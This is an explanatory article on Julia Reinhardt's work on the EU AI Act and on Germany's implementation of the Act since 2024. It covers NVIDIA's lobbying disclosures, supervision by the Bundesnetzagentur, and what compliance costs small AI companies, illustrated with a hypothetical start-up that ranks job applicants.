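# Julia Reinhardt on putting the EU AI Act into practice

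## Julia Reinhardt's work on the AI Act and the question she asked of it

Julia Reinhardt is a German technology policy specialist and former diplomat. For about four years, until early 2024, she worked on how start-ups and small companies could put the European Union's planned rules on artificial intelligence into practice. Those rules became the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is being phased in until August 2028. Since April 2024 she has been head of public policy for Germany at the chip maker NVIDIA.

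In a speaker biography for the Berlin conference Rise of AI, Reinhardt says her subject is how European approaches to AI regulation "can be implemented by start-ups and small businesses", so that they "actually have the societal impact that we hope for". Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation that funded part of the work, warned more bluntly that rules nobody can put into practice may end up as "paper tigers".

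Her question covers both companies and everyone else, so counting compliant companies would answer only half of it. A start-up could complete every document the law demands and still sell recruitment software that discriminates against applicants. Another could build its product carefully but break the law because it had nobody to write the documentation.

### From data protection to AI

Reinhardt studied European Studies in Osnabrück and international relations at Sciences Po in Paris, according to the policy organisation RegHorizon. Stiftung Mercator says she was a diplomat from 2002 to 2015, with postings in Rome, Berlin and San Francisco, while Reinhardt herself counts 15 years. According to Atlantik-Brücke, a German association for transatlantic relations, her work included technology policy, coordinating Germany's positions in the EU, and crisis management in the Middle East. She was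 also Germany's media spokesperson on the US West Coast.

As a diplomat, she took part in the early EU negotiations on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since May 2018. The GDPR is the closest precedent for the AI Act in that it binds small organisations as well as large ones and applies to companies outside Europe that serve people inside it. By 2021, Reinhardt had spent four years advising technology companies and non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area on European regulation, according to her speaker profile at MIT Technology Review, and she helped start-ups apply the GDPR.

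### The fellowship years

Her first fellowship on AI was at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. As a Fellow in Residence in San Francisco, she assessed the opportunities and limits of European approaches to "trustworthy AI", the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. At that stage she was asking what such rules could offer American businesses and campaigners.

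In March 2021, about a month before the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, Reinhardt ran a session at Mozilla's annual festival with Branka Panic of AI for Peace, Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society and Ivana Bartoletti of Deloitte. The programme entry, Mozilla Festival's *Will new European AI regulation have GDPR-like impact worldwide?* (2021), begins by noting that the GDPR had prompted other governments to write their own privacy laws. Not every EU technology policy had been as influential abroad. The speakers asked what the AI rules would look like, how they would guide developers outside Europe, and whether they could protect rights and remove discrimination far beyond the EU. The entry contains no recommendations. Reinhardt wanted answers from the audience for her fellowship, and wrote that she would benefit from three reactions as much as from thirty.

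The Mozilla Foundation (2021) listed two more appearances that spring, a talk on 9 April about how people outside the EU saw its regulation and another, "Policies We Need", at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's annual AI conference. It also listed an announcement from ForHumanity, a non-profit that drafts audit criteria for AI, of a crowd-sourced project to help companies comply with the new European regulation. The project included work by Reinhardt and was closer to her later subject. In the summer the Mozilla Foundation added "What AI Regulation means for Silicon Valley". She also discussed the GDPR's effects in Silicon Valley, and the difficulties of the coming AI rules, on the podcast Voices of the Data Economy. These titles and summaries show when she was interested in the subject, but not what she recommended.

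Reinhardt next became a Senior Fellow at Stiftung Mercator, then worked at the European New School of Digital Studies, part of the Europa-Universität Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). She did some of this work at the AI Campus Berlin, a shared site for AI companies and researchers. Her focus had shifted from how far European rules reach to how they are put into practice. An earlier version of her Rise of AI biography described the Mozilla and Mercator fellowships as a study of what small AI companies "across the globe" could do to prepare for the coming guardrails and apply them.

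Reinhardt's fellowships dealt with the AI Act while it was still being negotiated, before any company had tried to comply with it. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Council of the EU gave its final approval in May 2024, a month after Reinhardt had joined NVIDIA.

### How the Act works

The Act is fundamentally product safety law. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), two American law professors, place it within the "New Legislative Framework", the EU's general scheme for regulating products. Under this scheme, legislators set essential requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised European standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply. Before selling a product, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment or pays an outside body to do it. National authorities inspect products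 once they are on the market. Makers of lifts and toys have followed this routine for decades, but it is new to most young software companies.

The Act sorts AI by the risk of its use:

- It prohibits a short list of practices outright, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
- It allows high-risk systems under conditions. A system can fall into this class because its use is on a list of sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or policing, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Some systems in the listed areas escape if they perform only a narrow preparatory task and do not profile people.
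- It imposes transparency duties on some other systems. A chatbot's users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect.
- It leaves most remaining AI, such as spam filters, almost free of specific duties.

A company's duties also depend on its role. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer uses the system in its professional work. If a start-up sells software that ranks job applicants, the start-up is the provider and the employer that buys the software is the deployer. The provider has most of the duties for a high-risk system, including risk management, technical documentation and the conformity assessment. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and arrange for human oversight. But a deployer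 that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, and providers of the most powerful models have further duties on safety and security. These rules matter to small companies because many build products on someone else's model and need information from its provider for their own compliance. The Act obliges the provider to supply that information. In *The EU's AI Act at One Year*, Mozilla recalled that it had long pressed for rules on large models.

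Supervision is split along similar lines. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and systems that providers build on their own models. Market surveillance authorities in the member states check most other systems and can impose penalties. In Germany, a national law called the KI-MIG has designated these authorities since July 2026. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model will therefore normally answer to a national authority for the tool, while the American company answers to the AI Office for the model.

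The duties start to apply on different dates. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026 and August 2027.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions; the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
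| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, with a short transition period for the marking of output by generative systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

AI literacy, in the first row, means that staff who work with AI should understand it well enough for their task. It was the first duty to reach ordinary companies, including those that only use AI. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, explains that start-ups must comply if they develop, use or sell AI in the EU, and that this extends to internal systems that serve operations in Europe. Julia Apostle, a lawyer at the firm, said in a video for Orrick (2025) that the Act has no exemptions for start-ups or small companies.

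### Should size matter?

The case for starting where Reinhardt did rests largely on fixed costs. A provider needs roughly the same technical documentation for a product with ten customers as for one with ten thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that the work costs €100,000. That is 10% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in €1 million, and 0.01% for one that takes in €1 billion. The large company probably also employs lawyers who have done similar work under the GDPR.

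A company that cannot afford to comply may withdraw its product, sell itself to a larger rival, or carry on without complying and hope to avoid inspection. If it carries on, the duty does nothing for the people assessed by its software. If it withdraws or sells, the market shifts towards companies with legal departments, whether or not their products are safer. On this view, a duty that small companies cannot afford to meet favours large ones without protecting anyone.

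There is some evidence for the premise. Jarvers, Ullstein and Grossklags (2025), in *Uncertainty as a Primary Barrier for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 21 small and medium-sized German AI companies and interviewed 13 people from such companies and the wider industry. Company size and earlier experience with compliance significantly affected how well firms thought they could implement the Act, and the interviewees lacked time, money and staff. The sample is small, and the survey measured companies' expectations of themselves, which may differ from what they can do. Fraunhofer SIT (2026), a German research institute for IT security, similarly finds in a white paper on start-ups that the EU's recent digital laws largely ignore company size, which leaves a gap between what the laws require and what young firms can manage.

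"Protects nobody" goes too far, though. If a careless company gives up a dangerous product because it cannot meet the requirements, the law has protected the people who would have bought the product or had it used on them. The cost argument is strongest when a company would have built a safe system but could not prove that it was safe.

The main objection to special treatment is that the harm a system does depends on how it is used, not on the size of the company that made it. Five people can write a program that ranks applicants for hundreds of employers. An applicant whom the program wrongly rejects loses the same job whether the provider has five employees or fifty thousand, and a small provider may have tested its product less. Small companies also build high-risk systems. appliedAI Institute's *Wer nicht wagt, der nicht gewinnt?* sorted 628 German AI start-ups into the Act's risk classes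 and found a high-risk share well above the Commission's original assumption. The exact share should be treated with some caution, since missing detail about the products limited how far the sorting could be automated. The finding strengthens both sides, because more young companies face the heavy duties than the legislators expected, and exempting them would leave more high-risk systems unchecked.

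Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the Act, accepted part of each argument in an article on the website of the investor Brighteye. He granted that small companies can build harmful systems, but thought that tiers of compliance, with some duties falling away below a certain turnover, would have suited small companies best without necessarily sacrificing safety. Whether he is right depends on which duties would fall away. Dropping the requirement to test for discrimination would save companies money but leave the applicant less protected, whereas cheaper ways of proving that a system is safe would reduce fixed costs without weakening that protection.

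The legislators mostly eased the procedure for small companies. These companies have to meet the same requirements as larger ones for a high-risk system, but the Act provides for simplified documentation, lower assessment fees and dedicated channels for advice. It also caps their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover; for larger companies, the cap is the higher of the two. Mazzini judged that the fees, templates and advice help, but do not fundamentally shift the burden of compliance.

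## Reinhardt at NVIDIA and the German implementation since 2024

Julia Reinhardt moved to NVIDIA in April 2024, a few weeks after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act and about four months before the Act entered into force. She had previously worked as a fellow on how small companies could apply the European rules. NVIDIA, an American company, designs the chips on which most developers train and run large AI models, and it also sells software and publishes its own AI models. Reinhardt represents the company as its head of public policy for Germany. NVIDIA earns more when companies and governments use more AI, so it has a commercial interest in how the authorities apply the Act.

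Reinhardt keeps in contact with federal and state policymakers, think tanks and associations from Berlin, according to Atlantik-Brücke. No public statement by her since April 2024 on standards, codes of practice, supervisory authorities or the AI Office has turned up. Her undated biography for Rise of AI has one sentence about the job, in which she says she focuses on "understanding how nations can navigate the pros and cons of artificial intelligence" in support of their economic, social and sustainability goals. The next sentence mentions start-ups, but only as the subject of her earlier work. The emphasis on nations fits a job spent largely with governments, but it does not show that her views have changed. NVIDIA's positions do not show that either, since a lobbyist presents her employer's positions whether or not she shares them.

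### NVIDIA in the German lobby register

Organisations that lobby Germany's federal government or federal parliament (the Bundestag) must disclose their lobbyists, their spending and the subjects they lobby on in a public register. NVIDIA GmbH, the German subsidiary, first registered in February 2022. In its August 2026 entry, Lobbyregister's *NVIDIA GmbH* (2026), the company names two lobbyists: Reinhardt and the managing director, Ludwig von Reiche.

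NVIDIA added the AI Act to its list of subjects on 24 May 2024, within two months of Reinhardt's arrival, and removed it on 3 November 2025. According to its one-sentence position in Lobbyregister's *Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the company supports a swift German implementation of the Act that helps the single market and takes account of AI's capacity for innovation.

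Almost any business could agree with that sentence, because it doesn't specify which authority should supervise AI, how strictly, or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. It also covers only part of the Act's purpose. *Status Update*, an undated set of slides by Evelyn Graß, head of AI at the economics ministry, lists four main objectives of the law. The first is safe AI systems that respect fundamental rights, and the second is legal certainty for investors. NVIDIA mentions the market and innovation but not safety or rights. The omission is not very significant, because companies use these entries to declare their own interests.

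The company's yearly declarations, the first of them in Lobbyregister's *NVIDIA GmbH* (2025), hardly differ:

| | February 2024 to January 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying costs | €190,001–200,000 | €200,001–210,000 |
| Full-time posts | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Written submissions on specific legislation | None | None |
| Public grants above €10,000 | One, from the German research ministry | Three, from the European Commission |

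These are modest sums for one of the world's most valuable companies, and they cover far more than the AI Act. NVIDIA lists 19 fields of interest, from labour law and road traffic to defence, and does not break the sums down by field. More importantly, NVIDIA declares in the August 2026 entry that it has never sent the government or parliament an opinion on a specific bill. It lobbies by talking to the Chancellery, ministries and members of the Bundestag, and by inviting them to discussion events. Outsiders cannot check what its representatives may have said there about the AI Act.

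NVIDIA GmbH also hired the consultancy FTI Consulting to arrange meetings with senior officials and members of the Bundestag, according to FTI's September 2025 declaration in Lobbyregister's *Weiterentwicklung der nationalen KI-Strategie* (2025). The subject was the regulatory framework for developing and using AI in Germany, which is broad enough to include the AI Act, although FTI filed the assignment under the government's national AI strategy.

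NVIDIA gave no reason for dropping the Act from its list in November 2025, before the German bill had reached the cabinet. On the same day it removed a second subject, its general support for the government's AI action plan, which it had declared in Lobbyregister's *KI-Strategie und KI-Aktionsplan* (2025). The shared date suggests that NVIDIA was more likely tidying its entry than making a decision about the Act.

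The last law on the list is the Energy Efficiency Act, on which NVIDIA makes a substantive argument. Regulators often judge data centres by their power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a site consumes divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. NVIDIA objects that this ratio doesn't measure how much computing the site does with that electricity. A data centre that installs better chips and doubles its output on the same electricity gets no better score. The objection is reasonable, and it also serves NVIDIA's commercial interest in selling better chips. NVIDIA has published nothing comparable on the AI Act in the register.

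### A law almost a year late

Germany did badly on speed, NVIDIA's one clear request. The Act is an EU regulation, so its duties bind companies directly, without a German law. But each member state had to name the authorities that supervise companies and approve outside assessors, and set the procedures for penalties, by 2 August 2025.

Germany missed the deadline. The governing coalition had broken up in November 2024, and the next government took office only in May 2025. A ministerial draft followed in September. According to *KI-MIG decided*, a blog post by the consultancy Advisori, the cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026. The bill then went to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, and to the Bundestag. The resulting law, the KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026, 361 days after the deadline.

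Businesses wanted supervisors sooner because, without the German law, they had duties under the Act but no authority with the legal power to tell them how Germany would enforce those duties. In a position paper of 13 March 2026, the industry federation BDI (2026) urged parliament to pass the government's bill quickly to give companies legal certainty. It asked above all for harmonised, lean and user-friendly enforcement. NVIDIA's position is similar, but the BDI was not speaking for NVIDIA, which does not list the federation among its memberships.

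NVIDIA belongs to Bitkom, the German digital industry association. AIDAQ's *AI Act comes to Germany* reports that when the cabinet adopted the bill, Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said it would determine whether the AI Act became a driver of innovation or a bureaucracy project in Germany. He said the administration already spreads responsibility across the federal government, the states and individual sectors. Bitkom has many members with different interests, so its statements are weak evidence of NVIDIA's views and even weaker evidence of Reinhardt's.

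The delay probably harmed companies less than the dates suggest. Two days before the KI-MIG took effect, the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so most providers of such systems did not yet need a supervisor. People affected by AI had more reason to complain, because the ban on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2025, and for a year after the deadline Germany had no market surveillance authority to enforce it.

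### The Bundesnetzagentur and the states

Under the KI-MIG, the main supervisor is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecommunications, energy networks, post and railways. It is the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact for questions about the Act, and the central office for complaints. It will inspect, for example, AI in radio equipment and certain systems used in managing workers, running critical infrastructure and education (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also enforces the prohibitions and the transparency duties in its own areas. Anyone can send it a complaint about a breach of the Act, and it passes on those that belong to another authority.

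The agency is also supposed to help. Its president, Klaus Müller, calls it "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem". The agency's AI Service Desk, which was already running when the law took effect, mainly serves small companies and start-ups. They can use an online tool for a first estimate of a system's risk level, look up current European guidelines and codes of practice, and get help with training their staff. The agency is also setting up a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which companies can develop and test AI systems with a regulator's guidance.

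This makes the same agency responsible for both advice and enforcement. A start-up gets answers from people who know how the rules work in practice, but it may hesitate to describe a product that might not comply to an agency that can penalise it. How the agency separates the two jobs will affect how many companies use the service.

Not every company will deal with the Bundesnetzagentur, because the law leaves existing supervisors in charge of the sectors they know. Take three hypothetical start-ups:

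- One sells software that ranks job applicants. It would normally answer to the Bundesnetzagentur.
- Another sells credit-scoring software to banks, where BaFin, the financial regulator, is responsible.
- The third makes an AI system for broadcasters, and would deal with the media authorities of the states.

The Coordination and Competence Centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is there to coordinate these authorities' work and support them in difficult cases. The states can also choose to delegate their powers over AI systems to the agency.

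This arrangement is a compromise in an old German dispute. The constitution leaves the execution of most laws to the 16 states, even when the federal parliament has passed them, and state authorities inspect many ordinary products. The argument for central supervision is that few public bodies can afford people who understand both AI and product law, and spreading these experts across many offices wastes their skills. Two offices may also interpret the same requirement differently, which adds to a small company's already heavy fixed costs. Data protection is a warning, since the states have their own authorities there and companies have long complained of diverging interpretations.

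The states also have good arguments. An inspector who has spent years on medical devices or machines knows better than a telecommunications regulator how such products fail, even when they contain an AI component. Companies also keep their existing contacts, which the Bundesnetzagentur itself presents as an advantage of the hybrid model. In some areas, dividing power is also a safeguard, and Germany deliberately keeps media supervision away from the federal government.

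The value of the compromise to a small company depends on what happens when two authorities disagree. The trade publication Euro Security argued in *AI Regulation* that the Bundesnetzagentur needs the power to set binding guidelines, not just to coordinate. The agency's account of the new centre mentions support and coordination, but no power to overrule anyone. If the centre has no such power in practice, a start-up whose product falls between two sectors could still get two different answers. Guidance from Brussels may make this less likely, since the Act's requirements are the same in every member state. The main test of the arrangement will come after December 2027, when the first high-risk duties start to apply.

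### NVIDIA as a company under the Act

NVIDIA also has its own duties under the Act because it puts a family of general-purpose AI models, called Nemotron, on the European market. The Act regulates such models but not chips. A provider from outside the EU needs an authorised representative inside it, whom the AI Office can contact. For Nemotron, this is NVIDIA GmbH, the subsidiary Reinhardt lobbies for.

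NVIDIA has not signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they meet their duties. The company says so in its public summary of the training data for Nemotron 3 and 3.5, dated 10 August 2026. It was also absent from the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in September 2026. That list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the German developers Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

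A company may legally decline to sign, but it has the same duties as a signatory and must show in some other way that it meets them. One of those duties is the training summary. NVIDIA's is detailed in places. The company lists dozens of other companies' models that it used to generate synthetic training data, and says that its crawlers respect websites' instructions reserving their rights. It gives less detail in the field for the most relevant domains it crawled, where it names only GitHub and YouTube. It left that field empty in the summary for an earlier model, Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, although it had confirmed using crawlers. The AI Office will have to judge whether such answers are enough.

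At NVIDIA's 2025 conference in Paris, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for regulating AI applications rather than the technologies behind them, according to *GTC Paris*, a report by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association. Much of the AI Act already takes this approach. The rules on general-purpose models are the exception, because they apply to a model before anyone has decided how to use it.

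Huang's view has a good argument behind it, since the same model can summarise recipes or reject job applicants, and only the second use calls for strict checks. Applied strictly, however, his principle would free NVIDIA from its duties as a model provider and leave its customers' duties in place. Start-ups that build on NVIDIA's models would lose their legal right to information about those models, and would have to rely on goodwill or on a contract they are too small to negotiate. A large supplier's interests can therefore diverge from those of the small companies Reinhardt used to study. They agree more easily on quick decisions and uniform supervision, because both benefit from them.

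No public statement by NVIDIA on the Digital Omnibus has turned up. The company did not list the amendment, which had taken effect about three weeks earlier, in its German register entry of 19 August 2026. The German register does not cover lobbying in Brussels, so the omission does not show whether NVIDIA lobbied there.

NVIDIA now has more at stake in Germany. Euronews' *Investment summit* (2026) reports that the federal government struck an AI deal with the company at a summit for investors on 20 October 2026. Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI* describes the deal as a joint declaration of intent to advance models for "physical AI", meaning AI that perceives and acts in the material world, for example in robots. The two sides want to bring industrial AI into widespread use and build an industrial AI ecosystem in Europe. Where such AI counts as high-risk,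 many of the duties will fall on the manufacturers that build NVIDIA's technology into their machines. German authorities will supervise these manufacturers, so the government is promoting a technology that its own authorities will have to check, in partnership with a company that wants customers to adopt it quickly.

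## Can small AI companies comply? Duties, standards and support

Germany now has authorities to supervise the AI Act, but it is still unclear whether small companies can comply with it. The best evidence comes from three German studies published in 2025 and 2026. A hypothetical start-up illustrates the duties. Neither the studies nor the example is Reinhardt's.

### A start-up that ranks job applicants

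Suppose a twelve-person start-up with a yearly turnover of €2 million sells employers a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the start-up is the provider.

The program is high-risk because the Act's list of sensitive uses expressly includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The exception for narrow preparatory tasks does not apply, even though a human recruiter makes the final choice, because predicting how well someone will perform at work is profiling.

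The company then has to manage the risks. It lists the ways the ranking could harm applicants, for example by marking down people with career breaks. It judges how likely and how serious each harm is, and reduces the risk. It repeats this for as long as the product is on the market.

Data governance is probably the hardest duty. The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the company must look for bias and correct it. To check whether the program disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin, the company needs data on their ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally forbids it to process. The Act makes an exception if synthetic or anonymised data are not enough to detect and correct the bias. The company must then restrict access to the data, share them with nobody and delete them after correcting the bias.

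It also needs enough applicants. Suppose the program shortlists 20% of one group and 15% of another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with an ordinary statistical test, the company needs about 900 applicants from each group. A young company with a few customers may not have that many.

The remaining duties are more familiar to software engineers. The company must write technical documentation on the program's design, data and test results. The program must log events automatically so that someone can later trace what it did, and the company must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Recruiters must be able to understand the program's limits, overrule a ranking and stop the program. The company must manage these duties through a quality management system, meaning written procedures for testing, changes, complaints and incidents.

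For recruitment software, the Act provides for conformity assessment by internal control, in which the company checks its own procedures and documentation against the requirements without needing an outside assessor. The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, and registers itself and the program in an EU database before the sale.

The sensible reading of the law is that all this starts on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, postpones the sections on classification, requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers until then. It doesn't postpone the section that contains the procedures for conformity assessment and registration, but it does postpone the provider's duty to follow them, and until the requirements apply there is nothing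 to assess the program against.

The law firm COBALT points out that the transparency duties already apply, but they would affect the company only if it added something like a chatbot that interviews applicants.

A small company that breaches its duties as a provider faces a maximum fine of 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. If its turnover is €2 million, the maximum is €60,000. For a large company, the maximum is at least €15 million.

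Complying may well cost more than €60,000. A study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, cited in appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, estimated that compliance for one product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. That estimate predates the final law and concerns a company four times as large, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Still, the fine alone might not persuade a founder to comply. The stronger incentives are that an authority can order the program off the market and employers may refuse to buy it without proof of compliance.

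### What the company can rely on

Harmonised standards would help most. The Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, but a programmer needs to know what to measure and how. A standard can specify this, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The standards are late. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, counted roughly 35 standardisation activities at CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible. The Commission first wanted results by April 2025, then by the end of August, but the bodies had still not published the standards in November. In July 2026, EU legislators again gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. No evidence has been found that the Commission had cited a full set of standards in the Official Journal by early December 2026.

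The start-up can still comply without standards, but it has to devise and justify its own tests, often with the help of a paid expert. Using standards takes time too. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that implementing a single one usually takes at least twelve months, even with outside help. Each text also costs €100 to €300. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that such standards must be freely available, but the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have sued the Commission to protect their copyright.

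The code of practice for general-purpose AI models is less directly useful, because it is written for the companies that make the models. Its transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to respecting websites' machine-readable objections to crawling, among other things. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. But if the start-up builds on a signatory's model, it can expect documentation in a known format.

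Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a start-up that adapts a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of one only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Engineers estimate that computing power at about six calculations per parameter of the model and per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If the start-up adapts the model with 100 million tokens from job applications, it uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations, or one 50,000th of the threshold, so ordinary adaptation would not make it a provider of a general-purpose model.

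Getting information about the model is the more practical problem. A small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models had been trained. From December 2027, a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. The Digital Omnibus added a fine for breaking this duty. The fine should help buyers with little bargaining power, if the authorities use it.

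The Act also offers small companies several kinds of procedural relief, but they help the twelve-person company unevenly:

| Help | What the amended rules provide | Use to the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A simplified form from the Commission, which outside assessors must accept | Less writing, but the same subjects to cover |
| Quality management | Simplified procedures for all small companies, no longer only for those with fewer than ten staff | Newly eligible, unless it has partner or linked enterprises |
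| National sandbox | At least one in operation by 2 August 2027 | Supervised testing, four months before the duties start |
| AI Office sandbox | Optional, only for systems the AI Office supervises | Normally none if it builds on another company's model |
| Assessment fees | Lower fees for small companies | None, since it assesses itself |
| Monitoring after sale | Commission guidance with a template by 2 September 2027 | Useful, but only three months before the duties start |

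On 19 May 2026, the Commission also published draft guidelines on high-risk classification. The guidelines matter more to companies with borderline products than to a company that ranks applicants.

The Digital Omnibus extended several of these measures, including the lower cap on fines, to "small mid-caps", companies that have grown too large to count as small. Growing companies therefore face a less abrupt increase in duties, but start-ups share these advantages with competitors many times their size.

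### What the studies found

The appliedAI Institute for Europe studied 628 German start-ups and collected 2,451 AI uses from their websites. Five language models voted on the risk class of each use, and two reviewers checked the result. Of the 559 start-ups the institute could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. None sold a prohibited system. Human resources was among the business functions with the highest concentration of high-risk start-ups.

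The institute compares its high-risk share with the 5% to 15% that the Commission assumed in 2021, but the Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute counted companies and classed each by its riskiest use. Start-ups had about four uses each. If only 7% of uses were high-risk, and the four were unrelated, about 25% of start-ups would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). A start-up's products usually resemble each other, so the real share of uses is probably higher than 7%. The reviewers also ignored the exceptions for narrow tasks, which inflates the high-risk count. The study shows that many young companies will have to deal with the high-risk rules, but it does not prove the Commission wrong.

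Sixty-nine start-ups remained unclassified because their websites had too little information or the classification depended on how customers would use the product. A battery analysis tool, for instance, might or might not perform a safety function. The founders know their products better than outside reviewers but usually know less about the law.

Folschweiller (2026) found, in the Fraunhofer SIT white paper *Zwischen regulatorischem Anspruch und praktischer Umsetzbarkeit*, that small companies' own judgement of whether their systems are high-risk matters a great deal. She questioned seven founders from three teams between October and December 2025. All three teams knew the AI Act, but two saw no immediate effect on their business because they considered their systems not to be high-risk. She did not test whether they were right. Founders who are wrong about this will not look for a standard,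 a form or a sandbox, because they don't think they need one. Three teams are too few to show how common this is, and the evidence comes only from the founders' own accounts.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas consulted a wider group through 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants, drawn from companies of different sizes and from civil society. The Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned the study, with support from the German AI Association, an industry body. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the study doesn't measure how many companies share a view.

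Most participants supported the Act's aims, but one central complaint was its poor coordination with other EU laws and sector-specific rules. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German risk management rules for banks. Tiplu, a medical software company, wanted one assessor to check its products under both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to limit duties where certain product laws already give equal protection, and by moving machinery largely under its own law. Recruitment software benefits little from these changes because its main overlap is with the GDPR.

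One of the interviewed companies, Empion, closely resembles the hypothetical start-up. It is a German company that makes hiring software, and it had begun preparing early, with risk analyses, validation and documentation. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible", but said in the same interview that compliance was "virtually impossible" for smaller companies because they lack resources. Both can be true, because a company that already tests its product carefully has much less left to do than one that has never documented anything. Zerhusen also complained that, because nobody was enforcing the law yet, companies that took it seriously were at a disadvantage to those that ignored it.

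### Does the postponement help?

The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems like the start-up's sixteen more months to comply. The legislators argued that the extension was needed because the standards and national authorities were late, which would have raised costs too much.

Industry's best argument for postponement is that the original date would have hurt the companies the rules were meant to guide. Large companies can pay for expert opinions on what an undefined requirement means. A company of twelve people would have bought an opinion in 2026 and perhaps rebuilt its procedures a year later, once the standard appeared. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted enforcement to begin only when standards and sandboxes were fully in place. Hacker and colleagues also considered a postponement justified.

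Civil society groups answered that a delay rewards those who caused it. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a digital rights group, accused large technology companies of raising objections at the last minute and then citing the lost time as a reason to allow more. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which litigates for civil rights, expected the same discussion to recur a year later. He also thought a formal delay unnecessary, since new authorities are short of staff and tend to be lenient at first. During a postponement, however, they cannot pursue even deliberate and very serious violations.

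The rule for existing products strengthens this argument. If the start-up puts its program on the market before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design afterwards, the high-risk duties do not apply to the program. The start-up can keep selling the same version to new customers. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design doesn't change, and they have until 2 August 2030. Software companies change their products often, so many will eventually lose this protection, but the postponement also gives them sixteen more months to launch products under the old rules. Anti-discrimination law and the GDPR still protect applicants in the meantime, but they don't require the vendor to test its ranking for bias before selling it.

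How well small companies can use the extra time depends on which standards and support arrive during it. In early December 2026 the start-up has just under twelve months left, about as long as companies say they need for one standard. Sandboxes and the monitoring template may not be available until the last four months. The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that the necessary support was ready, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates, which makes planning easier but leaves companies exposed if the standards are delayed again. The start-up can already assemble test data, build logging and look for bias without a standard. The postponement is useful for that work, but a company that waits for the standards before starting will waste most of the extra time.

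### Exemptions or support?

Gabriele Mazzini would have preferred tiers of compliance by company size. The start-up illustrates the burden on small companies, since its first year of compliance would cost 11% to 16% of its turnover if the 2021 estimate applied unchanged. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana Technologies, said that a start-up in a high-risk field has to hire a regulatory officer alongside its technology chief from the first day. Other interviewees saw customers turning to large vendors because the customers assumed those vendors complied.

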